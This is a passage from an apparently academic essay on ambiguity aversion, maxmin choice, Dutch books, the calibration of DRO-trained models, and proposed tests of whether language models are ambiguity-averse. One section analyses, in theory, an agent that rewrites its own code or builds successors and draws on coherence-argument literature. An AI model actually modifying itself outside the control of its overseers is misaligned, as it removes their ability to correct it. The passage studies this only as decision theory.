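Elga's agent forgoes a gain, whereas Al-Najjar and Weinstein describe an agent that ends up, in every state, with less than it could have had. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent can take the act f3, which pays 10 on black or yellow, for free, or pay a small fee, say 1, to learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, the agent wins 10. If not, the agent bets on black or red for the same prize.

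The agent prefers f4, which pays on red or yellow. f4 is worth 5.67 after the fee, while f3 has a worst case of 3.33, so the agent pays the fee. If it then learns that the ball isn't yellow, prior-by-prior updating again makes it switch to black.

| | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent planned (f4 less the fee) | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| What it gets (f3 less the fee) | 9 | −1 | 9 |
| What it could have had for free (f3) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

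Economists call this agent naive because it doesn't foresee its own switch. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say that nobody should call such a choice rational. Siniscalchi fully agrees, though he otherwise defends ambiguity aversion against them. He requires rational preferences to be transitive and never to lead to a strictly dominated choice, and he regards naivety as a form of bounded rationality.

Both of the usual remedies prevent the loss. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would switch to black and that the fee would therefore gain it nothing, so it takes f3. An agent that can commit pays the fee, bets on red as planned, and keeps a guaranteed expected payoff of 5.67. Since the two sides agree about naive choice, the example counts against one way of implementing worst-case decisions, not against ambiguity aversion itself.

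### A trained predictor posts one price

Most models trained on worst-case objectives aren't agents of this kind. A classifier typically outputs one probability for each label, and these add up to 1. If it bet on those probabilities, it would have a single price for each ticket, as de Finetti wanted. However it was trained, every bet it accepted would have an expected value of at least zero under its own probabilities, so no set of bets placed at the same time could be a Dutch book. The exceptions are systems that output a set of distributions. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), for instance, uses DRO to train groups of models that together express a range of probabilities. Anyone who acts on such a range needs a further rule for choosing.

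A learner can set coherent prices that are still bad. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) shows that the best worst-case predictor is the one ordinary training would aim for if all the data came from the distribution in the set with the highest unavoidable loss. If an event's frequency could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, the model outputs 0.5, because that is the hardest frequency to predict.

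If the true frequency is 1/3, someone who knows this can sell the model tickets worth 0.33 for 0.50 each and gain 1/6 per ticket on average. The gain isn't certain, because the seller loses 0.50 on a single ticket one time in three and still has about a 14% chance of being behind after nine independent tickets. After 900 tickets, the expected gain is 150 with a standard deviation of about 14, so a loss for the seller is almost impossible. In practice, the model's owner would suffer much as they would from a Dutch book. Unlike a Dutch book, though, this requires the seller to know something the model doesn't, and a trader with better information can profit in the same way from an ordinary model.

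### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies. For example, the event happens in 70% of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 0.7. Verma and colleagues explain that users care about calibration because it lets a hospital that treats patients above some risk threshold apply that threshold directly to the model's output. If the hospital's costs were different, it could use the same model with a different threshold. If the model instead gave 0.5 to patients whose true risk is 1/3, a hospital with a threshold of 0.4 would treat patients it should leave alone.

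Calibration isn't enough, since a model that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated. For squared error and many other losses, the expected loss is the sum of the calibration error and the refinement error, which is the uncertainty that remains once you know how often the event follows each output. For a constant output of 0.5, squared error splits as follows.

| True frequency | Calibration error | Refinement error | Expected loss |
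|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 1/3 | 0.028 | 0.222 | 0.250 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

The worst-case objective here gives the model the same loss at every frequency, but the model is calibrated at only one of them. Verma and colleagues prove that calibration can differ across the set in this way even for the best possible worst-case predictor.

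In experiments, worst-case training often makes models less confident, and whether that helps depends on how overconfident they would otherwise have been. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary counterparts. Most of the ordinary models were far too confident, while the robust ones were less so and were better calibrated when the data changed slightly. But the correction can go too far, and *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) found that the 23 robust models it examined tended to be underconfident. If such a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to answers that are right 80% of the time, a trader who buys its tickets at 0.70 gains an average of 0.10 per ticket.

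*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) uses DRO to improve calibration directly. Scientists often train a network on simulated data to infer which parameters produced an observation. When simulations are scarce, the network's 90% regions may contain the true parameters much less than 90% of the time. Laplante and colleagues trained against the worst case in a Wasserstein ball around the simulations. When trained on 900 simulated universes, the ordinary network was severely overconfident about two cosmological parameters. Of the four methods they tried, the robust network came closest to its stated coverage.

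They also varied the radius on a predator-prey simulator. Test loss fell as the radius increased to 0.14, then rose because the network had become too conservative. In their main comparisons they chose the radius by measuring calibration on held-out simulations, so they defend the worst case on instrumental grounds.

Group DRO can instead worsen calibration. In one benchmark from *Change is Hard* (2023), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3 percentage points for ordinary training, 0.9 for CVaR-DRO and 13.5 for group DRO. But the ordinary model was of little use as a classifier. It was right 98.3% of the time overall, but its average accuracy across the two classes was 50%, which a model can get by always predicting the common class. Group DRO raised that average to 90.4%. Both models ranked cases about equally well, so group DRO seems mainly to have shifted probability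 towards the rare class. That helps a user who wants to catch rare cases, but it makes the probabilities poor prices for bets.

Users can often repair the outputs without retraining. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) studied a related form of reliability, in which a model returns a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one cut-off score for all images, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of bird photographs but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Across eight combinations of dataset and network, the choice of training method changed coverage of the worst group by up to 36 percentage points. With a separate cut-off for each group, it changed that coverage by at most 2.4 points. The cut-offs are set using labelled data, so they are less reliable when later cases differ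 from those data.

The same kind of repair works for prices. If the event has occurred in a third of recent cases with an output of 0.5, the user can replace 0.5 with 1/3 and remove the trader's advantage. A user who expects the frequency to change may have a good reason to keep 0.5. But a user who expects it to stay at 1/3 and still bets at 0.5 accepts an expected loss in return for a guarantee they don't need.

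### Agents that trade repeatedly

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objection applies in full when an agent keeps a set of distributions, re-solves its worst-case problem after each piece of news, and manages a portfolio without looking ahead. Suppose such an agent holds f3. A trader offers f4 in exchange for f3 and a fee of 3. The worst-case value of the agent's position rises from 3.33 to 3.67, so it accepts. If the agent then learns that the ball is yellow, it has lost the fee, because both tickets pay 10. If it learns that the ball isn't yellow, it prefers f3 and pays another 3 to swap back. This is a Dutch book, because the agent ends up 3 or 6 worse off than if it had done nothing, while the trader takes no risk and needs no knowledge of the urn.

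The agent would have been safe if it had judged each trade alone. It would have refused to swap f3 for f4, which gives up 10 on black to gain 10 on red, because there may be no red balls. The proof for one-off bets extends to this case. If the agent updates prior by prior and accepts only trades whose expected value is at least zero under every distribution it then holds, the expected total is at least zero under each of its original distributions, so no sequence of trades can lose for certain. But the same agent turns down the sure gain of 5 in Elga's example.

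| Design of the maxmin agent | Elga's two bets | The two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each trade alone | Rejects both, gains 0 | Refuses the first, keeps f3 |
| Counts its holdings but doesn't look ahead | Rejects both, gains 0 | Makes both, loses 3 or 6 |
| Counts its holdings and foresees its later choices | Accepts both, gains 5 | Refuses the first, keeps f3 |
| Stores the best plan in advance | Accepts both, gains 5 | Makes the first only, keeps f4 |

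An agent that updates a single distribution by Bayes' rule would choose the same way under all four designs, because expected values add up from one trade to the next. A maxmin agent has to plan ahead to get the same protection against a certain loss without giving up sure gains, so it needs to know roughly what offers will come.

If it can't know that, the designer can have it record the positions it has given up and refuse any trade that would leave it worse off than one of those positions in every state still possible. After making the first swap and learning that the ball isn't yellow, the agent would refuse to swap back, because f3 less 6 is worse than f3 whether the ball is black or red.

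## Test whether a trained model behaves as an ambiguity-averse agent

A programmer who writes a maxmin agent can work out in advance how it will bet. Researchers have to test a trained model, because its training objective doesn't determine how it will choose and its weights don't show which objective produced them.

### Objective, output and choice

The worst-case forecaster from the discussion of calibration outputs 0.5 for an event whose frequency could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the event happens. An agent that maximises expected value using this forecast will buy the ticket at any price below 0.50 and sell it at any price above 0.50. The agent is neutral towards ambiguity, although a worst-case objective shaped its forecast.

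Ten models trained in the ordinary way on different samples might give outputs ranging from 0.3 to 0.6. An agent that judges each trade by the least favourable of the ten outputs would buy only below 0.3 and sell only above 0.6. This agent is averse to ambiguity, although nobody trained its models on a worst-case objective.

A language model that acts as an agent makes the choice itself, so there is no separate choice rule to inspect. Its training objective ranks settings of the weights only by their loss on the training cases. Two settings with the same loss can therefore answer a question about an urn differently if the training cases included nothing like it.

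### One tilted belief can explain a robust rule

Even a system that solves its worst-case problem perfectly can look like an expected-utility maximiser. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for the game in which a bookie picks a distribution before any evidence arrives. They assume finitely many outcomes and actions, a closed set $\mathcal P$, and an agent that may randomise. If $L_\delta$ is the loss from decision rule $\delta$ and $\delta^*$ is a minimax rule, there is a distribution $P^*$ for which

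$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[L_{\delta^*}]=\min_{\delta}\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[L_\delta]=\min_\delta\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_P[L_\delta].$$

The first equality means that $\delta^*$ is also the best choice for someone who believes $P^*$. Because $P^*$ is a weighted average of members of $\mathcal P$, it lies in the convex hull of $\mathcal P$, and in $\mathcal P$ itself if $\mathcal P$ is convex. Someone who watches the agent in a single problem therefore can't tell whether it is guarding against all of $\mathcal P$ or holds the tilted belief $P^*$.

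Whether the agent can randomise matters here. Consider an agent that must pick one of three tickets on a draw from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The first ticket pays 9 on black, the second 10 on red and the third 10 on yellow. A maxmin agent that can't randomise takes the black ticket, which has an expected value of 3, because either of the others could be worth nothing. No belief about the 80 balls can justify that choice, since at least 40 of them must be the same colour and a ticket on that colour is worth at least 3.33. A maxmin agent that can randomise tosses a coin between red and yellow, because this guarantees an expected value of 3.33. The coin toss is also a best choice for an agent that believes there are 40 balls of each colour.

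But that person would be equally happy to take the red ticket every time. The theorem shows that a robust rule is among the best choices under $P^*$, possibly tied with others. $P^*$ also depends on the problem, and no single belief explains both of Ellsberg's choices unless the options are tied. A test for ambiguity aversion therefore usually needs two problems and some way to rule out ties.

### What the weights can't reveal

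*Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) cites a similar equivalence for training: when the radius of a divergence ball shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the average loss plus its standard deviation. For a $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\rho$, the worst case is the average loss plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation across cases, as long as no case's weight would have to fall below zero. With $\sqrt\rho=0.2$, a model with an average loss of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 1.0 scores 0.70, while a model with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.65. The worst-case objective therefore selects the second model, but someone who merely dislikes uneven losses could make the same choice.

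In classification, a worst-case objective may not change which classifier is chosen. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies balls of fixed radius in the family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler and $\chi^2$. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the adversary can only move weight from cases the classifier gets right to cases it gets wrong. With $\sqrt\rho=0.2$, a 10% error rate becomes 16% in the worst case and a 20% error rate becomes 28%. The ranking of classifiers stays the same, so the one with the lowest worst-case error is the one with the lowest ordinary error, unless the adversary can push every classifier's error to 100%.

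In practice, engineers train on a smoother loss. For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues prove that any stationary point of the robust problem (a point where small changes to the weights have no first-order effect) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The steeper loss can make the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a change in the data. They propose limiting the adversary to shifts with a known structure.

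Changing the mix of groups in the data can often let ordinary training match group DRO. Słowik and Bottou (2022) prove in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* that at any local minimum of the highest group loss, some weighted average of the groups' gradients is zero. Otherwise a small step could reduce every group's loss at once, including the highest. In their illustration, an ordinary linear classifier is right on 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority, while the DRO classifier is right on 83% and 82%. Because the loss in that example is convex, the DRO classifier is also a solution to ordinary training on a suitable mixture of the two groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) contains a similar proof for convex losses.

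A neural network's loss is non-convex in its parameters. Słowik and Bottou give a counterexample for non-convex losses in which the DRO solution is a local maximum of the reweighted loss, so ordinary training would move away from it. They expect this to be rare in very large networks but haven't proved it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is convex in the predicted probabilities, so *MixMax* (2024) optimizes for robustness over functions rather than parameters, by finding an optimal mixture of the data.

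Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse, that any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture of groups is a local minimum of some DRO problem, provided the designer can subtract a suitable constant from each group's loss. The same weights could therefore have come from either kind of training, so finding out a model's attitude to ambiguity requires looking at its choices.

### Two bets with a bonus for unknown odds

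Ellsberg's original choices leave room for ties. An agent that believes there are 40 balls of each colour is indifferent in both of his problems, and a habit of taking the stated odds would make it look averse to ambiguity. A small bonus on the unknown side removes this explanation. Offer the agent these two choices about the same urn:

1. Win 10 if the ball is black, or win 11 if it is red.
2. Win 10 if the ball is red or yellow, or win 11 if it is black or yellow.

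Let $b$, $r$ and $y$ be the agent's probabilities for the three colours, and let $u$ be its utility for money, with $u(0)=0$. Choosing the 10 both times requires

$$u(10)\,b\ge u(11)\,r\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(10)(r+y)\ge u(11)(b+y).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $u(10)\ge u(11)$, which is false for anyone who prefers more money. So an agent that maximises expected utility under a single distribution cannot produce this pattern, whatever its attitude to risk and even if it doubts that 40 balls are black. A maxmin agent that considers every composition possible produces it, because its worst-case expected payoffs are 3.33 against 0 in the first problem and 6.67 against 3.67 in the second.

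Language models answer with some randomness, and their beliefs may vary between conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in separate chats, gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. One contradictory pair of answers is therefore weak evidence. But any single belief justifies taking the 10 in at most one of the two problems. If the model's beliefs vary in the same way whichever problem it sees, the share of chats in which it takes the 10 in the first problem plus the share in the second is at most 100%, apart from sampling error. Picking at random also gives a total of 100%, while the maxmin agent gives 200%.

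The tester can measure the strength of the aversion by raising the larger prize until the agent switches. If the agent values money in proportion to the amount and accepts that a third of the balls are black, switching at 13.33 in the first problem means it treats the chance of red as 0.25, and switching at 11.43 in the second means it treats the chance of black or yellow as 0.583. These chances would add up to 1 for an agent with a single distribution, since the ball is either red or not. Here they fall short by 0.167, which is the width of the agent's range for the chance of red. That range corresponds to between 30 and 50 red balls.

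Each choice between two bets reveals little, so a tester might also ask the model to choose portfolios. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes checking a model's purchases against a condition that holds exactly when one prior and one concave utility function could explain all of them. For example, an investor might buy more black tickets than red when black costs more, and more red than black when red costs more. Under expected utility, the first purchase implies that black is likelier than red, and the second implies the opposite. A maxmin investor may make both purchases if yellow tickets are expensive the first time and cheap the second, because an investor holding many yellow tickets needs red ones as a hedge.

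### Ruling out other explanations

Ellsberg's urn appears in many textbooks, so a model may repeat the usual answer without weighing the odds. Rewording the problem helps, for example by replacing the balls with parts from three factories, but changing its structure is a better test. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) changes the structure of another famous gamble to see whether models evaluate risk coherently or only give human-like answers. For the urn, the tester can state that at least 50 balls are red, which makes red the better bet under every possible composition, although its exact odds remain unknown.

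| Choice offered | Expected utility | Maxmin | Habit of taking stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 on black, or 11 on red | Depends on belief | Black | Black |
| 10 on red or yellow, or 11 on black or yellow | The 11, if it chose black above | Red or yellow | Red or yellow |
| 10 on black, or 10 on red, with at least 50 red balls | Red | Red | Black |
| Pay 1 not to learn whether the ball is yellow | No | Yes, if it foresees a switch | No |

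The last row uses the problem in which yellow wins whichever colour the agent backs. A maxmin agent that has stored its plan has no reason to pay, so an agent that declines may still be averse to ambiguity. The tester should also offer to reveal the ball's exact colour before the bet for a price of 1. An agent that turns this down probably hasn't understood the task, since knowing the colour would guarantee that it wins 10.

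Several other controls are cheap to add.

- Swapping the colours and the order of the options shows whether the model favours a word or a position.
- Asking how many red balls there could be, and what each bet pays under a given composition, identifies runs in which the model misread the problem.
- Letting the model name the winning colour after someone has filled the urn removes any reason to suspect a rigged bet.
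- Drawing the number of red balls by lottery, with every number from 0 to 80 equally likely, makes the chance of red exactly one third. A model that avoids this urn just as strongly may be avoiding two-stage problems, not unknown odds.
- Multiplying all the prizes by 1,000 helps to separate theories. If utility is proportional to money, maxmin predicts the same choices, while Hansen and Sargent's entropy penalty predicts more caution at higher stakes.

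The tester can also test directly for imitation. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports an experiment on the origins of decision bias in which models were told how most people had responded to a series of coin-toss lotteries. The tester could adapt this to the urn by telling the model, in half the runs, that most people bet on red. If none of those people saw inside the urn, their bets carry no information about it, so a model that follows them is copying.

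### Language models and Ellsberg's questions

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put two of Ellsberg's questions to four language models from 2023 and 2024, namely GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each model gave the usual human answers in all 100 of its runs. People vary more. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) found that individual choices fitted expected utility as well under unknown odds as under known ones, though how well different theories fitted varied considerably from person to person.

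The 400 identical answers don't establish that the models were averse to ambiguity. In the questions that Bini and colleagues adapted, a bettor compares an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to an urn with an unknown mix, first for a bet on red and then for a bet on black. A model that assigns equal probability to both colours in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns for both bets. If it always breaks ties in favour of the stated odds, it gives the same answers as humans without being averse to ambiguity.

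Models do have tie-breaking habits. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), most of nine models gambled on only 11% to 38% of trials when a gamble and a sure payment had the same expected value. When the values differed, five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble on at least 94% of trials where it was worth more and at most 10% of trials where it was worth less. A modest bonus should therefore be enough to distinguish tie-breaking from aversion in these models.

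In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models choose between a 50–50 urn and an urn with an unknown mix, both offering the same prize. They describe the result as "near-complete ambiguity aversion". One of the models, Qwen3-4B, followed expected value closely when the odds were known, so general caution doesn't explain its choices. But only one colour paid and neither urn carried a bonus, so either a pessimistic belief about that colour or a tie-breaking habit would explain them. The preference was also easy to shift. Prompting the model to feel sad strengthened it, while adding a "sadness" direction to the model's internal activations weakened it, especially at high stakes.

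### Current models and expected utility

Evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from gambles with known odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The paper treats 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral. This value is probably below 10, the gamble's average payoff, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and the model chose a sure 10 over the gamble. That would be another case of breaking a tie in favour of the safe option.

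Claude Opus 5 was an exception to this trend. It was more averse to risk. Its valuation also varied more across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with no more than 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Showing all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its valuation by 1.46 tokens. Variation of that size could hide the effect of a one-token bonus, so a tester would need larger bonuses and more runs for this model.

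Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models increasingly calculate expected values. I doubt that this predicts what they will do with Ellsberg's urn, because they have to supply a probability when the problem gives none. If a model splits the 80 balls evenly, it will take the 11 in both problems. If it uses the smallest possible number of winning balls each time, its arithmetic will look just as careful, but it will behave exactly like a maxmin agent.

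*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to testing choices under unknown odds. They fitted utilities to the stated preferences of 23 models and compared the utility of each lottery with the expected utility of its outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the models had to infer the probabilities themselves, as with the winner of a future election. In those cases, the gap had a correlation of −0.68 with scores on a general-knowledge test. This is moderate evidence against strong ambiguity aversion in the more capable models. But the experiment included no pair of bets on which a model's choices could have been inconsistent with every single probability distribution, and a small average gap can hide a consistent bias on a few kinds of question.

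A good overall fit to expected utility has the same weakness. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) estimates how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet follow expected utility on insurance claims and Ellsberg-style urns, but says explicitly that the method cannot test for ambiguity aversion. The method fits the beliefs that best explain a model's choices. If an ambiguity-averse model is given only problems that one tilted belief can explain, it will score well. If it is given both of Ellsberg's problems, the method will treat the contradiction between its choices as noise. To detect the aversion, the statistical model needs a parameter for it.

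None of these experiments offered a current model both of Ellsberg's problems with a bonus for choosing the ambiguous bet, or let it pay to avoid learning a fact. We therefore don't yet know whether current models are averse to ambiguity, although testing this would cost very little.

### Human text or a worst-case objective?

If a language model passes up the bonus in both problems, a worst-case training objective is only one possible cause. The model could also have learned to do so from text written by people, who often prefer known odds, or from raters, who may reward answers that sound prudent. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, and they conjecture that training on human feedback is part of the reason. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that fine-tuning can give a model a specified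 economic preference, so a developer could also create an attitude to ambiguity, either on purpose or by accident through the choice of examples.

To isolate the effect of the objective, a developer can fine-tune two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, using ordinary direct preference optimization for one and the robust version for the other, and then run the test on both copies and the original. Suppose the shares of chats in which the model takes the 10 add up to 160% for the original, 165% for the ordinary copy and 166% for the robust one. The model is averse to ambiguity, but the worst-case objective has added almost nothing, so dropping it would not remove the behaviour. To do that, the developer would have to train on the choices themselves, for instance with the penalty for violations that Andrews proposes. If the totals were instead 90%, 92% and 150%, the worst-case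 objective would be responsible for the aversion, and a developer who kept it would need to justify the agent's choices as well as the training loss.

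## Work out whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep ambiguity aversion

A developer can retrain a model to remove its ambiguity aversion. An agent with access to its own code could remove the aversion itself, or write a successor that chooses by a different rule. Whether it would want to depends on how it judges the result. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a rational agent would swap its goals for ones that are easier to achieve. They find that it wouldn't if it foresees the effects of the change and evaluates them by its current goals.

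A maxmin agent can apply the same test. It works out what each possible successor would do, calculates the expected loss under the least favourable distribution in its own set, and builds the successor with the smallest such loss. Unlike an agent with a single distribution, it may already know that its preferences will shift when evidence arrives, so it has a reason to consider rewriting itself.

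### Three successors

Take the blood test again. Two thirds of patients respond to a drug, nobody knows how the test result relates to the response, and each wrong prediction costs 1. The agent can write three kinds of successor:

- A re-solving successor conditions every distribution in the set on each result and then looks for the best worst case.
- A plan-keeping successor carries out the plan that was best before any result arrived.
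- A single-prior successor adopts one distribution, updates it by Bayes' rule and minimises its expected loss.

| Successor | What it does | Greatest expected loss per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Re-solving | Tosses a coin for each patient | 1/2 |
| Plan-keeping | Predicts a response for everyone | 1/3 |
| Single prior: result unrelated to response | Predicts a response for everyone | 1/3 |
| Single prior: result always matches response | Predicts whatever the test shows | 1 |

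The agent would accept up to 1/6 in added loss per patient to have the plan-keeping successor instead of the re-solving one.

A single-prior successor does equally well if it has the right prior. Under the conditions of Grünwald and Halpern's theorem, such a prior exists for any problem the agent can describe in advance, but other plans may do just as well as the agent's plan under that prior. For example, if the guard's successor puts the chance of a threat on channel A at 20%, every plan looks equally good to it, and always watching B could lead to a loss of 4. The agent would also have to write a rule for breaking ties, which amounts to writing the plan.

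The timing of the rewrite also matters, because rewriting prevents later reversals but doesn't undo one that has already happened. If the agent gains access to its code only after reading the first patient's result, it already prefers the coin toss for that patient. It would therefore write a successor that tosses a coin for the first patient and predicts a response for all the others.

### Problems the agent can't yet see

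An agent that writes a successor usually doesn't know exactly what the successor will face. Suppose the successor will face one of the two bets used earlier to test for ambiguity aversion, on Ellsberg's urn of 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. In the first bet, it chooses between 10 on black and 11 on red. In the second, it chooses between 10 on red or yellow and 11 on black or yellow. A fair coin decides which bet it faces. The table gives each policy's lowest expected payoff, as the agent would calculate it before the coin lands.

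| Successor's policy | One urn for both bets | A separate urn for each bet |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 10 in both | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Take the 11 in both | 5.50 | 1.83 |
| Take the 10 in the first bet, the 11 in the second | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Take the 11 in the first bet, the 10 in the second | 3.33 | 3.33 |

With one urn, taking the 11 in both bets is worth 5.50 whatever the urn contains. Half the time the successor needs a red ball and half the time it needs a ball that isn't red, so the unknown number of red balls cancels out. A successor that considers the three colours equally likely would take the 11 each time, as the agent wants. If the successor instead applied the maxmin rule after seeing which bet came up, it would take the 10 each time and guarantee only 5.00. In this case, an ambiguity-averse agent would build a successor that isn't averse to ambiguity.

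If someone fills a separate urn for each bet, the ranking changes. The first urn may have no red balls and the second no yellow ones, so taking the 11 in both bets guarantees only 1.83, and the agent wants a successor that takes the 10s. A single-prior successor will do that only if it puts the chance of red at no more than 30% in the first urn and at least 39% in the second, although the two urns have the same description. The agent could write this prior if it knew which urn went with which bet. But if the urns were then swapped between the bets, the successor would take the 11 both times.

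So one prior can match the maxmin plan across several problems only if the agent knows the problems in advance. An agent that doesn't know them has a reason to hand down its whole set of priors and let the successor plan once it sees the bets. But by waiting, the agent loses the extra 0.50 whenever the bets turn out to share an urn.

### Does reflection lead to expected utility?

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, predicted in 2008 that self-improving systems would move towards maximising expected utility, whatever their original design. In a talk about this work, which Self-Aware Systems published as *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he argues that such systems will try to clarify their goals because real situations bring goals into conflict. A program that plays both chess and checkers needs a way to weigh one game against the other, and a utility function provides it. This is a good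 reason to have a utility function, but a maxmin agent also has one and differs from an expected-utility maximiser only in how it handles unknown odds.

An argument about exploitation bears more directly on unknown odds. As Thornley (2023) presents it in *There are no coherence theorems*, the argument has two premises. The first is that certain theorems prove that any agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another available strategy. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents won't follow dominated strategies. The conclusion is that their choices will fit expected utility. Thornley replies that no such theorems exist. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines a similar argument, inspired partly by Omohundro, and also concludes that it fails.

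The plan-keeping successor is evidence for the critics' view because it breaks the sure-thing principle without following a dominated strategy. Its plan is among the best under some prior, so no other plan has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. Yet with separate urns it takes the 10 in both bets, which no agent with a single belief about both urns would do.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* defends the weaker claim that these arguments show a pressure on agents, not a guaranteed result. It also recounts an objection by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that any behaviour, even constant twitching, maximises expected utility for some utility function. Nate Soares's post *Knightian uncertainty* (2014) shows that maxmin is easy to redescribe in this way. His "Paranoid Perry" is a Bayesian who is certain that nature will settle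 every unknown against him after he chooses. "Cautious Caul" believes that all the worlds in the set exist and cares only about the one with the worst odds. Both maximise expected utility while choosing as a maxmin agent does. The prediction that agents will come to maximise expected utility therefore rules out ambiguity aversion only if it also rules out beliefs like Perry's and values like Caul's.

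Soares thinks we should rule them out. In a follow-up post, also titled *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares argues that maxmin doesn't even provide the caution that attracts people to it. Suppose an agent has one of two boxes, each with two drawers, and doesn't know which box it has. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of a prize big enough to give it a higher expected value than drawer B (anything above $99,200 would be enough). A maxmin agent considers only the worse box and picks drawer A, so it nearly always loses $1,000 if that is the box it has.

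Soares concludes that caution belongs in the utility function, where an agent can count a ruinous loss as worse than its dollar value suggests. This deals with the drawers, but it can't reproduce the choice of the 10 in both urn bets, because no utility function that values 11 above 10 explains that choice under a single belief. Soares wouldn't see this as a drawback, since he thinks nobody has a good reason to treat unknown odds differently from known ones. But a maxmin agent doesn't share that view, and his argument gives it no reason, by its own standard, to change.

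The same gap separates Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who expect reflection to end ambiguity aversion, from Siniscalchi, who thinks it may survive. If an agent judges successors by its present standard, reflection removes the reversals that trouble Al-Najjar and Weinstein, but not the preference for the 10s when the urns are separate. To give up that preference too, the agent would need some further standard, such as low average loss on past tasks, and would have to value worst-case performance only as a way of meeting it.

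### Keeping to a plan without paying for it

One of Soares's examples shows how much of the trouble comes from re-solving. Perry knows that one of two tennis players, Anabel and Zara, wins 99 matches out of 100 against the other, but he doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers him 2 to 1 on the player of his choice. Perry refuses because whichever player he backs may be the weaker one, and he would then expect to lose 97 cents per dollar staked.

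Now let the agent toss a fair coin to decide whom to back. Its chance of backing the stronger player is one half whoever she is, so it expects to gain nearly the full benefit of the generous odds:

$$0.5\times2-0.5\times1=0.50$$

per dollar. An agent that ranks whole policies by their worst case therefore accepts the bet, provided that the bookmaker can't predict the coin. But if the coin picks Anabel and the agent then re-solves, it again faces a worst case of −0.97 and withdraws. The missed profit is an objection to re-solving, and to forgetting that one can randomise, more than to the worst-case ranking.

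In 1990 the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a way to avoid such losses, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent keeps to its plan because it adopted the plan for good reasons. It doesn't need a device to bind it to the plan, so it saves the fee that a sophisticated agent would pay for commitment. Critics ask why anyone should act on an old plan when they now prefer something else. A program that reads its action from a stored plan never forms the later preference, so for a machine the resolute agent and the plan-keeping successor can be the same code.

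### Carrying the other branches along

Many plans are too long to store. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel began to publish in 2020, lets an agent compute its next step after each observation and still agree with its original plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, turn the theory into a working program for simple problems. In their version, every distribution $\mu$ in the set has a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and a policy with return $g$ has the score

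$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+b.$$

The agent chooses the policy with the highest minimum score. At the start, $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. Let $L$ equal 1 in histories that fit the new observation and 0 in all others. The update is then

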